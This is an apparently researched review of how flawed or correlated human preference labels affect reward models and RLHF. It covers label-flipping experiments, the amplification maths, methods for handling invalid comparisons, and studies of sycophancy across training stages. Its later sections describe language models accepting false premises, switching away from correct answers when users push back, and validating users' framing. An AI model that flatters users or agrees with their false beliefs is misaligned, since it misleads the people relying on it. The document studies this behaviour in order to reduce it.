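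The paper also calculates how little protection a large workforce gives when raters share working conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. An instruction not to skip unfamiliar prompts, like the one GlobalLogic reportedly gave, is one such shared condition.

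In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on HH-RLHF with some labels flipped, either at random or in a pattern that favoured shorter responses. One of their methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities and so needs no separate reward model. They also tested Dr. DPO, a variant for datasets with wrong labels. When the length pattern affected 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO.

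A method built to withstand wrong labels can fail when the errors follow a pattern. The model probably learned to score shorter responses higher, and did so even on pairs with unaltered labels. Raters could produce a similar pattern just by following instructions, such as NVIDIA's rule to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

However, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared three types of error and found that they did similar harm at the same rate. Below an error rate of 30%, a ten-point increase in errors lowered performance by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%. These results are compatible with the previous finding if the harm depends mainly on whether the errors correlate with a feature the model can learn, such as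 length or liveliness.

Some errors that this literature calls "systematic" are random by the usual definition. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested what it calls systematic shift noise, in which a graded preference moves one step up or down with equal probability, so the errors have no overall direction. Its other test replaced some grades with arbitrary ones. This error is also random, but it is much harder for a reward model to handle.

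### How later training enlarges a small gap

When the developer trains the language model on these scores, a penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model. The usual objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new response probabilities are from the old ones. The exact solution is

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

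where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so the odds of one response against another change by a factor of exp(gap / β).

With a gap of 0.41 and β = 0.1, that factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. If the original model accepted the false premise in 10% of its responses, the odds of acceptance were 1 to 9. Training raises them to about 58 to 9, so the trained model accepts the premise in 86.5% of its responses. The table shows the same calculation for the other two cases and for stronger penalties.

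| Labels | Raters who choose B over C | B's lead over C | Acceptance after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful raters | 20% | −1.39 | 2.7% | 0.7% | below 0.001% |
| Same raters, 20% of labels flipped at random | 32% | −0.75 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.006% |
| Mostly misinformed raters | 60% | +0.41 | 14% | 20% | 86.5% |

Randomly flipped labels make a visible difference when the penalty is strong and almost none when it is weak. The systematic error matters mainly when the penalty is weak, and it gets worse the harder the developer optimises.

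The 86.5% figure rests on idealised assumptions. It assumes that all responses accepting the premise share one score, that all corrections share another, and that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly. It also assumes that the language model reaches the mathematical optimum and can change its answers to this prompt independently of its answers to other prompts. In practice, developers often stop training earlier, and what a model learns from thousands of sound prompts affects how it handles this one. The value of β is also hard to interpret without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

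The result also depends on how often the original model accepted the premise. If it did so only once in 1,000 responses, the same 58-fold increase in the odds would raise the rate to about 5.5%. The faulty reward therefore has much less effect on a model that already names the correct winner almost every time.

A developer who looks only at the reward model's overall accuracy may not notice any of this. If prompts like the England one make up 3% of the test set, getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. If the test labels come from the same misinformed raters, a model that wrongly ranks B first agrees with 60% of the labels on these prompts, while one that correctly ranks C first agrees with only 40%. The faulty model would then score 0.6 points higher overall. To catch the problem, the developer needs to measure accuracy separately on false-premise pairs, using labels that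 reviewers have checked.

### The exact condition for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) worked out when this kind of training makes a model agree more with its users' false beliefs. They include beliefs that users imply but don't state, so responses A and B both count as agreeing with a false belief.

For a given prompt, let p be the share of the original model's responses that agree. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, M_other the same average over all its other responses, and Z the average over both groups. At the exact optimum,

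change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_other) / Z

If the original model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't, agreement therefore becomes more common if and only if M_agree is larger than M_other. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas contain exp(βr).) With the England numbers, this formula gives a rise from 10% to 86.5%.

When optimisation is weak enough, it is sufficient to compare the average scores of the agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues then trace those averages back to the raters' preferences. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in a pair to the correcting one. If there are enough labels and the Bradley–Terry formula describes the preferences perfectly, the agreeing responses have the higher average score if and only if the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these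 pairs is positive.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when agreeing responses have a lower average score than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the few terrible responses pull the average score for agreement slightly below that for corrections. Very weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. At β = 0.1, however, training would nearly eliminate the terrible responses and make the others more common, and agreement would rise from 10% to about 85%. A developer who checks only the average scores, or only the early part of training, could miss the increase.

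The condition on raters also fails if their preferences don't fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses and contradictory preferences, in which the average of log(P / (1 − P)) favours agreement but the fitted scores favour correction. They also show that, for real data, one can be sure of the bias's effect only if the bias is large compared with the reward model's fitting error.

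They then tested three public reward models on questions to which the user had added a mistaken guess or an unjustified challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's view and 64 that gave the facts, and scored them all with each model. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring response from larger sets, agreement with the user became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

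One set of responses came from an instruction to support the user and the other from an instruction to be accurate, so a more encouraging tone may explain part of the difference in score. The experiment also doesn't show why the reward models favoured agreement, and flawed labelling tasks are only one possible reason.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that bias can also arise when a rater shares the user's misconception and so prefers the response that agrees with it. This should happen most often when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. Someone who thinks England won is more likely to ask how they did it, and then to choose B, the response that agrees. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, but if they are right, a project can reduce the bias by having someone other than the prompt's author judge the responses.

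### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Wu, who secretly swapped raters' choices, also tested what wrong labels do to a reward model. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

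The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16.3% flipped labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The formula predicts that a model that fitted the labels exactly would lose half its gap for an 80% preference at 22% flipped labels, and that every gap would have halved by 25%. The larger model's figure is above that limit, so that model probably didn't fit the labels exactly. Wu estimated the halfway points from a curve through only five flip rates.

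Accuracy fell much more slowly than the score gap, as we would expect if random flips shrink the gaps without reversing them. The smaller model lost 0.9 points of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. But its choices differed from the clean model's on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were flipped, and on 20% of pairs when 30% were flipped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that moderate rates of flipping barely affected accuracy but changed how confident the reward models were.

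Wu made these flips in a dataset where, by Wu's estimate, 10% to 15% of labels were already wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) offers some support for that. It flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model disagreed with, and training on the changed data produced a better language model than training on the original. So Wu's random flips sometimes replace a label with a better one.

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, targeting either the easy pairs, where the score gap was largest, or the hard pairs, where it was smallest. Flipping the easy pairs left most of the signal intact, and the smaller model's choices differed from the clean model's on 23% of test pairs. Flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the choices differed on 40%. This would be a problem for labelling projects, because raters are most likely to guess or accept a wrong record when two responses seem equally good.

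The result is hard to explain, though. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This is true of correct labels, since the push on a pair shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows. But a flipped label on an easy pair produces a large push in the wrong direction (0.95 if the true gap is three points), so the formula implies that easy flips should do more damage.

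*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also seems to conflict with Wu's result, since flipping the labels on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength improved its reward model. Those pairs were probably already mislabelled, whereas Wu describes the hard pairs as ambiguous. In any case, raters who can't tell two responses apart would get about half of the labels wrong, while Wu reversed all of them.

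Wu also argues that reward models trained on worse labels rely more on length, but the main text mixes two measures. Wu reports a correlation between length and score that rises from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. The first figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. The Pearson correlation rises to 0.29 at 30% flipped labels, then falls to 0.15 at 50%. The models do seem to rely more on length up to 30%, but comparing 0.16 with 0.39 doesn't show how much more.

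### Picking the best of 64 responses

To see how bad labels affect what users would read, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response, starting with the first response alone and moving to sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses.

With the clean reward model, choosing from 64 responses improved the score by 0.335 over taking one at random. The improvement shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% it was effectively zero. Yet for every reward model, including the one trained with half its labels flipped, the model's own score for the chosen response rose as the sets got larger. This happens whatever the scores measure, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 32. A developer who tracks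 only the reward model's own score will therefore see it rise even if the chosen responses are no better.

The judge was trained on the same HH-RLHF labels, so if the original raters preferred lively falsehoods, it would also score them highly and the test would not reveal the problem. Picking from a fixed set of responses also has a milder effect than training the language model, because training can shift the model towards responses it would rarely have produced before.

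Flipped labels only approximate flawed tasks. Flipping assumes that each pair has a right answer and that the dataset records the wrong one. When both responses falsely say England won, neither label is right, and flipping the label would only mark the duller response as preferred instead of the livelier one. A closer experiment would add many such pairs to a clean dataset, keep the raters' choices, and measure how the resulting reward model scores corrections it never saw in training.

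## Keeping, repairing or removing invalid comparisons

When an audit finds a flawed comparison, such as the one between responses A and B, which both say England won Euro 2024, the developer can handle it in six ways.

| Treatment | Applied to A and B | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the pair | Neither response enters the training data | The reward model learns nothing about false premises from this prompt |
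| Reduce its weight | The preference for B counts for less | It still favours B |
| Relabel it | A becomes "chosen" | A is false too |
| Fix the prompt | Ask how Spain won | The project needs new responses, and users will still ask about England |
| Add a response | Pair C, the correction, with A and with B | Someone has to write or find C |
| Model the rejection | Train on "neither is valid" as a separate outcome | The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for it |

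### Deleting a pair after one vote

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues deleted a pair if any of its three to five raters chose "Neither response is valid". They say they did the same for their earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, but the earlier paper reports excluding only the votes themselves, which left some pairs with fewer than three usable grades. The later rule is safer when only one rater knows that Spain won, because her vote removes the whole pair instead of being discarded.

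Removing a pair when any rater rejects it still misses many flawed pairs. If each rater independently rejects a flawed pair 20% of the time, the chance that three raters all accept it is 0.8³, or 51%, so the rule removes 49% of flawed pairs. With five raters, it removes 67%. But if each rater also wrongly rejects 2% of sound pairs, the rule with five raters removes 1 − 0.98⁵ of those, or about 10%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 pairs, of which 700 are flawed.

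| Rule | Flawed pairs deleted | Sound pairs deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote from three raters | 342 (49%) | 547 (6%) |
| One vote from five raters | 471 (67%) | 894 (10%) |
| Two votes from five raters | 184 (26%) | 36 (0.4%) |

With five raters and the one-vote rule, about two-thirds of the deleted pairs are sound. Requiring two votes keeps nearly all the sound pairs, but also most of the flawed ones. It is better to send pairs with a single vote to a reviewer. At these rates, a pair with exactly one vote from five raters is 75% likely to be sound, while a pair with two or more is 84% likely to be flawed.

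These figures hold only if raters notice flaws independently. Suppose instead that half the flawed pairs are conspicuous, so that each rater rejects them 40% of the time, and nobody notices the flaws in the other half. The average rejection rate is still 20%, but five raters now remove only 46% of flawed pairs. Nearly all the remaining pairs have flaws that nobody notices, and these pairs are the most likely to push the reward model consistently in one direction.

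### Removing pairs or flipping their labels

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Ten of the methods combined one of five ways of finding suspect pairs with either removing those pairs or flipping their labels. Removing the pairs led to a language model with a higher average reward score than flipping did in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

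The best method used six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them preferred the "rejected" response. It beat training on the uncleaned data on all four datasets. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the pairs it marked in HelpSteer2 and found many bad prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping the label can't fix these prompts, and some of the marked labels were already correct.

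Another of their explanations is less convincing. They suggest that a committee is good at removing pairs in which both responses are harmful because its votes on them are mixed, but mixed votes make removal less likely when more than half of the models must reject the label. If six models each choose at random, that happens only 34% of the time, whereas a single model choosing at random rejects the label 50% of the time.

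Some of the results are also erratic. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing only the pairs that all six models flagged cut the average score from 6.3 to 3.3. The majority rule removes all of those pairs and more, yet it raised the score to 8.5. The scores came from another reward model, which may share the committee's biases. The study is reasonable evidence against flipping labels automatically, but it doesn't show how many of the removed pairs were flawed. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no correct labels to check against.

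### What the reward model no longer sees

If the developer deletes the comparison of A and B, the reward model no longer learns from it that the livelier falsehood is better, but it also doesn't learn that C, the correction, is better than both. In the toy reward model with one weight for liveliness and one for correcting the premise, deleting every prompt with a false premise would leave the second weight at its starting value. Ordinary prompts would still train the model to score lively writing higher, so B could still outscore C.

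Deletion removes the most data where the language models are weakest. If the two responses in each pair are independent and each corrects a false premise 30% of the time, 42% of pairs contain exactly one correction, and raters can make a useful comparison. In another 49%, neither response corrects the premise, and the developer would delete those pairs. If the models correct the premise only 5% of the time, about 90% of pairs have no correction and only 9.5% have exactly one.

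A developer who deletes flawed pairs should keep the prompts and record why each pair failed. These prompts form a list of questions that the models can't yet handle.

### When two wrong answers are worth comparing

Deletion can also waste information, because one wrong answer may be much closer to the truth than another. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a language model using only comparisons between wrong answers. They chose four tasks where they could measure how wrong an answer was: finding the shortest path through a network, filling three blanks in a knowledge puzzle, writing a biography, and answering commonsense questions. For example, if the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11.

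Three language models answered the questions, and the researchers discarded every correct answer. AI models then judged which of two wrong answers was better. The most accurate method had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps. GPT-4o gave the less wrong answer the higher score in 70.9% of those pairs. When it compared the two answers directly and no pairs were filtered out, it was right 56.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

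The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 4,000 of these pairs. The best set of pairs raised the model's share of correct answers by an average of 7.0 percentage points across four tasks. Nearly all of the gain came from shortest paths, where the share rose from 14.2% to 30.3%, and biographies, where it rose from 2.7% to 12.9%. It rose by one point or less on the other two tasks.

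Pairs with a correct answer usually worked better than pairs with only wrong answers. Yao and colleagues tried pairs with a correct answer on three of the tasks, where these raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the wrong-only pairs. On the knowledge puzzle, the model reached 78.7% accuracy with correct answers in the data and 56.5% without them. The shortest-path task was an exception, with 26.8% accuracy with correct answers and 30.3% without them.

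It is also unclear why the training worked, because the accuracy of the preferences was almost uncorrelated with the gain in correct answers across methods and tasks. Part of the gain may have come from something other than learning which answer was less wrong.

These results support keeping a pair of wrong answers if one is clearly less wrong by the standard that matters and the judge can tell which. Suppose response D says that England reached the final but lost to Spain on penalties. Spain won 2–1 without a shoot-out, so D is wrong, but it corrects the user's main mistake. The developer should keep a comparison in which D beats A. A and B give the same wrong answer to the main question, so their comparison doesn't meet this condition if raters choose B for its style.

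### Adding a response that handles the flaw

Changing the prompt is the obvious repair when the project caused the fault, for instance by losing an attachment. It is less useful for users' mistakes, since the language model has to learn to deal with those. For the England prompt, adding C is the better repair.

In the toy reward model, comparing C with A directly changes the weight for corrections. If raters choose C 95% of the time, that weight settles at log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. B scored 1.39 above A, so C would now score 1.55 above B, even if the flawed comparison stayed in the data.

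In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on legal prompts with missing information. They gave four language models 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages of legal text. In half of the cases, they had removed the passage containing the answer and everything else on its topic.

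An AI judge then labelled the responses. When the passages contained the answer, the judge preferred responses that attempted one, and among those, responses that were well supported, correct and complete. When the answer was missing, it preferred a response that declined to answer over any attempt. This produced 1,220 preference pairs. In 347 of them, declining was the right choice, and in another 610, the model should have answered but one response declined. The 610 pairs matter because a reward model trained only on the 347 could learn to reward refusals even when the passages contain the answer.

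The researchers used DPO to train Ministral-8B, a language model, and scored each response by the probability the model gave it. Training on the legal pairs at first raised accuracy on legal test pairs only from 59.3% to 61.9%. One problem was that attempted answers were about nine times as long as refusals, so a model could react to the length rather than to the missing evidence. The team rewrote refusals and bad answers to resemble the good ones in length and structure, and accuracy rose to 81.8%. Adding general, non-legal pairs raised it to 84.9%. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the rewritten style, because the test pairs were rewritten in the same way.

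On a general benchmark, the untrained model preferred declining in only 30% of cases where the answer was missing. After training on both kinds of pairs, it did so in 78%. The share of cases where it preferred an available answer also rose, from 74% to 93%. Each subset contains only about 50 pairs, but the gains are large.

Franzone and colleagues relied on AI judges rather than lawyers. Three other AI judges mostly agreed with the first, and using their labels would have left 91.7% of the preferences unchanged. The researchers didn't test whether their models would help another model write better legal answers. Their data cover missing evidence but not false premises. Still, the study shows that an unanswerable prompt can produce useful preference data if one response points out the problem.

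Corrections that people add by hand need the same care over length.

### A tie is not "both bad"

If nobody can supply C, the developer could try recording the raters' rejection as a tie. Two standard extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a separate probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* expresses both in terms of the score gap, d = r_A − r_B.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold α and calls those cases ties:

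P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

Davidson (1970) instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, with a parameter ν for how common ties are:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2))

P(B preferred) = e^(−d) · P(A preferred)

P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−d/2) · P(A preferred)

Rao and Kupper's model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with no ties, when α = 0, and Davidson's does when ν = 0. With α = log 3 and ν = 1, two equally good responses tie half the time in either model. If one response leads by two points, they tie 25% of the time under Rao and Kupper's model and 39% under Davidson's. Davidson's model keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between A and B among judges who choose one of them, but Rao and Kupper's does not.

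Neither model can represent "both bad", because their formulas use only the difference between the two scores. Two responses that each score −3 are as likely to tie as two that each score 3. Training on a tie moves the scores closer together but gives no information about how good either response is.

Recording the England comparison as a tie would still do less harm than recording a win for B. In the toy model, it would pull the weight for liveliness towards zero, so even a small positive weight for corrections would put C ahead. But it would teach the reward model that liveliness doesn't matter, which is wrong for the many valid prompts where users prefer lively writing.

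Developers who include ties also need a training method that models them. In translation and summarisation experiments, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* found that adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response labelled the winner, made the trained models worse. Labelling the same pairs as ties and using either of the paper's extensions to DPO avoided this decline. An automatic measure had selected those pairs for their similar quality, so the experiments don't cover cases where human raters reject both responses in a pair.

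### A threshold for acceptable responses

To represent "both bad", a model needs a fixed point to compare each response with. The simplest version adds a threshold τ:

P(valid) = σ(r − τ)

A response that scores exactly τ has a 50% chance of being acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, combine this idea with preferences by treating "reject both" as a third option that competes with the two responses. If R = r − τ for each response, then

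P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

and the chance of choosing A is e^(R_A) divided by the same sum.

Suppose 100 raters see the England comparison. Sixty reject both responses, 32 choose B and 8 choose A. The scores that fit these choices are R_A = log(8/60) = −2.01 and R_B = log(32/60) = −0.63. B still leads A by 1.39, as it did when raters had to choose, but both scores are now below zero. The chance of being valid is σ(−2.01) = 12% for A and σ(−0.63) = 35% for B. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on the choices of the 40 raters who picked a response would learn the same gap, but not where the scores lie relative to zero.

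The developer has to keep the rejections in their natural proportion. If the developer deleted half of them to balance the dataset, R_B would become log(32/30) = 0.06, and B would pass as acceptable. Rho and Lee warn against this kind of rebalancing.

Their formula is also weak when several responses share a fault. If the form added a third response just like B, the formula would predict that rejections fall from 60% to 45%. But a rater who rejects B because England didn't win would reject the third response too. Rho and Lee call the underlying assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting and accept that similar responses would need a more complex model.

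A threshold doesn't train the language model to write C either. The reward model could fit the rejections by lowering the scores of all responses to this prompt, including C, by the same amount. Later training compares responses to the same prompt, so this would have no effect. The threshold is more useful for detecting when no available response is good enough, so the system can decline to answer or ask a person for help.

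Rho and Lee tested that use with a very small language model that continued movie reviews. Across 1,000 prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 continuations instead of the first raised the number of bad outputs that the reward model rated acceptable from 104 to 210. Stricter thresholds, applied after 16 continuations and again after 32, cut the number to 63 with little loss of average quality. However, the study simulated its raters with the same formula that the reward model assumes, so real raters could be much harder to model. They might also reject a pair because they can't judge it, which the formula would treat as evidence that both responses are bad.

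### Weights and noise-robust losses

Developers often can't tell which pairs are flawed, so they may prefer to change how training treats uncertain labels. One option is to multiply each pair's penalty by a weight, such as 0.75 for a pair that is 75% likely to be sound. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead weighted pairs by strength of preference, counting a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. This raised their reward model's score on the RewardBench test from 91.5 to 92.7. But if raters call one falsehood much better than another, this weighting gives the flawed comparison extra influence.

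Lower weights help only when other data support a different result. If the comparison of A and B is the only evidence about liveliness in the toy model, B's lead settles at 1.39 whatever the weight.

Noise-robust losses instead try to undo the effect of wrong labels. A common type assumes that a fixed share ε of labels has been flipped at random. If the true share of raters who prefer a response is p, the recorded share is q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so the loss in effect solves for

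p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This works well when the assumption is true. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels turned an 80% preference for C into 68%, and the formula turns 68% back into 80%.

The same correction increases the error when raters share a misconception. If misinformed raters choose B over C 60% of the time, a loss that assumes 20% random flips raises the estimated preference for B to 67%, and B's reward lead over C grows from 0.41 to 0.69. In the comparison of A and B, 20% of raters chose A. The correction attributes all of those choices to random flips, so the estimated preference for B becomes 100% and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite.

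Published tests often use the error pattern that these methods assume. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the labels on a fixed share of pairs, chosen uniformly at random, to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory human judgements. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also flips labels to simulate noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gains against simulated errors were modest. A standard correction raised R², the share of variation in the scores that the reward model explains, from 0.642 to 0.668, and a more elaborate one raised it to 0.707.

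Even without such a correction, a model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* scored 75.7% on RewardBench after half of its training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones. The model trained on the original labels scored 84.3%.

In one experiment, Yeh and Li used real preference data without added errors to train models with rDPO, a version of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels. On the uncleaned data, rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 5.8 against 6.5 on HelpSteer2. Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with most of the six reward models improved rDPO's score on every dataset, so cleaning was still useful with a robust loss.

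## Whether flawed labels explain models that accept false premises

Cleaning the preference data will stop a language model from accepting false premises only if the model learned to do so from that data. It may already have accepted them before any rater compared its responses. Flawed labels could also teach the habit. If raters picked the livelier of two false accounts of how England won Euro 2024, a model trained on their choices might well tell users how England won.

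### Reasons to suspect the labels

Flawed labels could in theory lead models to accept false premises, since Shapira and colleagues showed that training can amplify even a small preference for agreement. The problem was already present in the first well-known use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and listed failing to detect false premises among the model's "simple mistakes". The researchers suspected that too few of the training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn how to handle them, and they didn't blame their raters.

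Sharma and colleagues gave the suspicion more direct support in 2023. According to the summary in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), they found that people and preference models (another name for reward models) often prefer well-written responses that agree with the user. This shows that labels can reward agreement, but not that labels are the main reason finished models agree. And a rater who prefers B, the lively falsehood, to C, the correction, has answered a sound task wrongly, which is a different fault from accepting a flawed task.

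In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

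### What people preferred in advice conversations

If labels teach models to accept a user's framing, preferred responses should accept it more often than rejected ones. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Social Sycophancy* for 1,404 requests for personal advice. They took 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of chatbot conversations) and 99 from the AI-labelled UltraFeedback.

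The ELEPHANT benchmark uses an AI judge to detect several ways that responses protect a user's self-image. One is accepting the user's framing, which means adopting the user's assumptions when the response should challenge them. For example, a longboarder who had fallen badly and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o accepted the framing and offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a person replied that fear was "a valuable friend".

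The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the framing.

This result makes a strong preference for accepting the framing unlikely, but a mild one could have gone undetected. Elsewhere in the study, language models accepted the framing in about 90% of their responses. If that rate held here and the two responses in each pair were independent, both would accept the framing in 81% of pairs and exactly one would in 18%, and only that 18% can produce a gap. If people chose the accepting response in 60% of those pairs, the overall gap would be 3.6 percentage points, and a sample of this size would have about a 90% chance of detecting it. If they chose it in 55%, the chance would be only about one in three. Mistakes by the AI judge and inconsistent scores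 from PRISM's raters would lower both chances.

The comparison also can't detect harm from pairs like A and B, in which both responses accept the false premise, because such a pair adds nothing to the difference in framing, whichever response the rater picks. In the toy reward model, this pair raised only the weight for liveliness, which could put B ahead of C. Emotional validation could have the same effect in advice conversations. If people reward warmth, and warm responses usually accept the user's assumptions, a model could learn to accept more assumptions even though nobody preferred acceptance itself. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their findings fit it.

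### Following three models through training

Yang and colleagues looked for the training stage at which models start accepting false premises. They tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Each base model first learns from example answers (instruction training) and then goes through preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

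Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks: ELEPHANT, one that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, and one that measures how often a model sides with the user's opinions. After instruction training, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

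The 92% somewhat overstates how much of the habit was in place before preference training. It is Tülu 3's score for siding with users' opinions before that training (84.8%) divided by its score afterwards (92.0%), but a model that ignored those opinions would still score about 50%. Of the 42 points above that level after preference training, 22 were present in the base model, instruction training added 13, and preference training added 7.

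The overall ELEPHANT score combines four measures, but the table shows only the one that concerns framing, as the percentage of coherent responses that accepted the user's framing. The advice questions are open-ended, the disputes are Reddit posts in which other users judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the loaded statements contain an assumption that a response could challenge.

| Model and prompts | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
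| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3, advice | 90.7 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| SmolLM3, disputes | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM3, loaded statements | 76.6 | 73.7 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| OLMo 3, advice | 93.9 | 90.1 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| OLMo 3, disputes | 95.9 | 87.7 | 70.3 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3, loaded statements | 86.2 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tülu 3, advice | 92.4 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Tülu 3, disputes | 89.0 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 91.7 |
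| Tülu 3, loaded statements | 82.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

Preference training raised acceptance in four rows and lowered it in five. The largest change was a 17-point fall for OLMo 3 on the disputes. The largest rise, 8.5 points for SmolLM3 on the loaded statements, shrinks to 4.3 points if incoherent responses are included. The base models already accepted most framings, but their acceptance rates are rough because only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent enough to count.

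During preference training, OLMo 3 therefore became more willing to challenge a user's framing but, in Blank and colleagues' experiment, also more likely to give up a correct answer. The wording of the challenge explains part of this contrast. The 12% and 32% come from challenges that named no alternative answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 switched 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% afterwards. The disputes in Yang and colleagues' first benchmark also named a wrong answer, and there OLMo 3's score rose by only 3.3 points. A question about how England won also contains a specific falsehood, so the results for named wrong answers are probably the better guide to it.

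### Labels that no rater gave

We can learn little about human raters from these models, because the preference labels for at least two of them didn't come from human raters. According to Blank and colleagues, about half of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs were labelled without a judge. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response in those pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. GPT-4.1 picked the better response in most of the remaining pairs. An AI judge also labelled Tülu 3's pairs.

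Yang and colleagues describe preference training in general as using human-annotated pairs, and suggest that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are. Their results show that a model can accept nearly every framing even when its own preference training used no human labels, but not what happens when thousands of raters choose between lively but false responses.

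Human preferences could also have influenced the open models earlier, during instruction training. Much of the data for that training consists of answers written by leading commercial models, which had gone through preference training. If raters taught those models to agree with users, the open models could have learned the habit by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and can't rule it out, because the commercial developers don't publish their training recipes.

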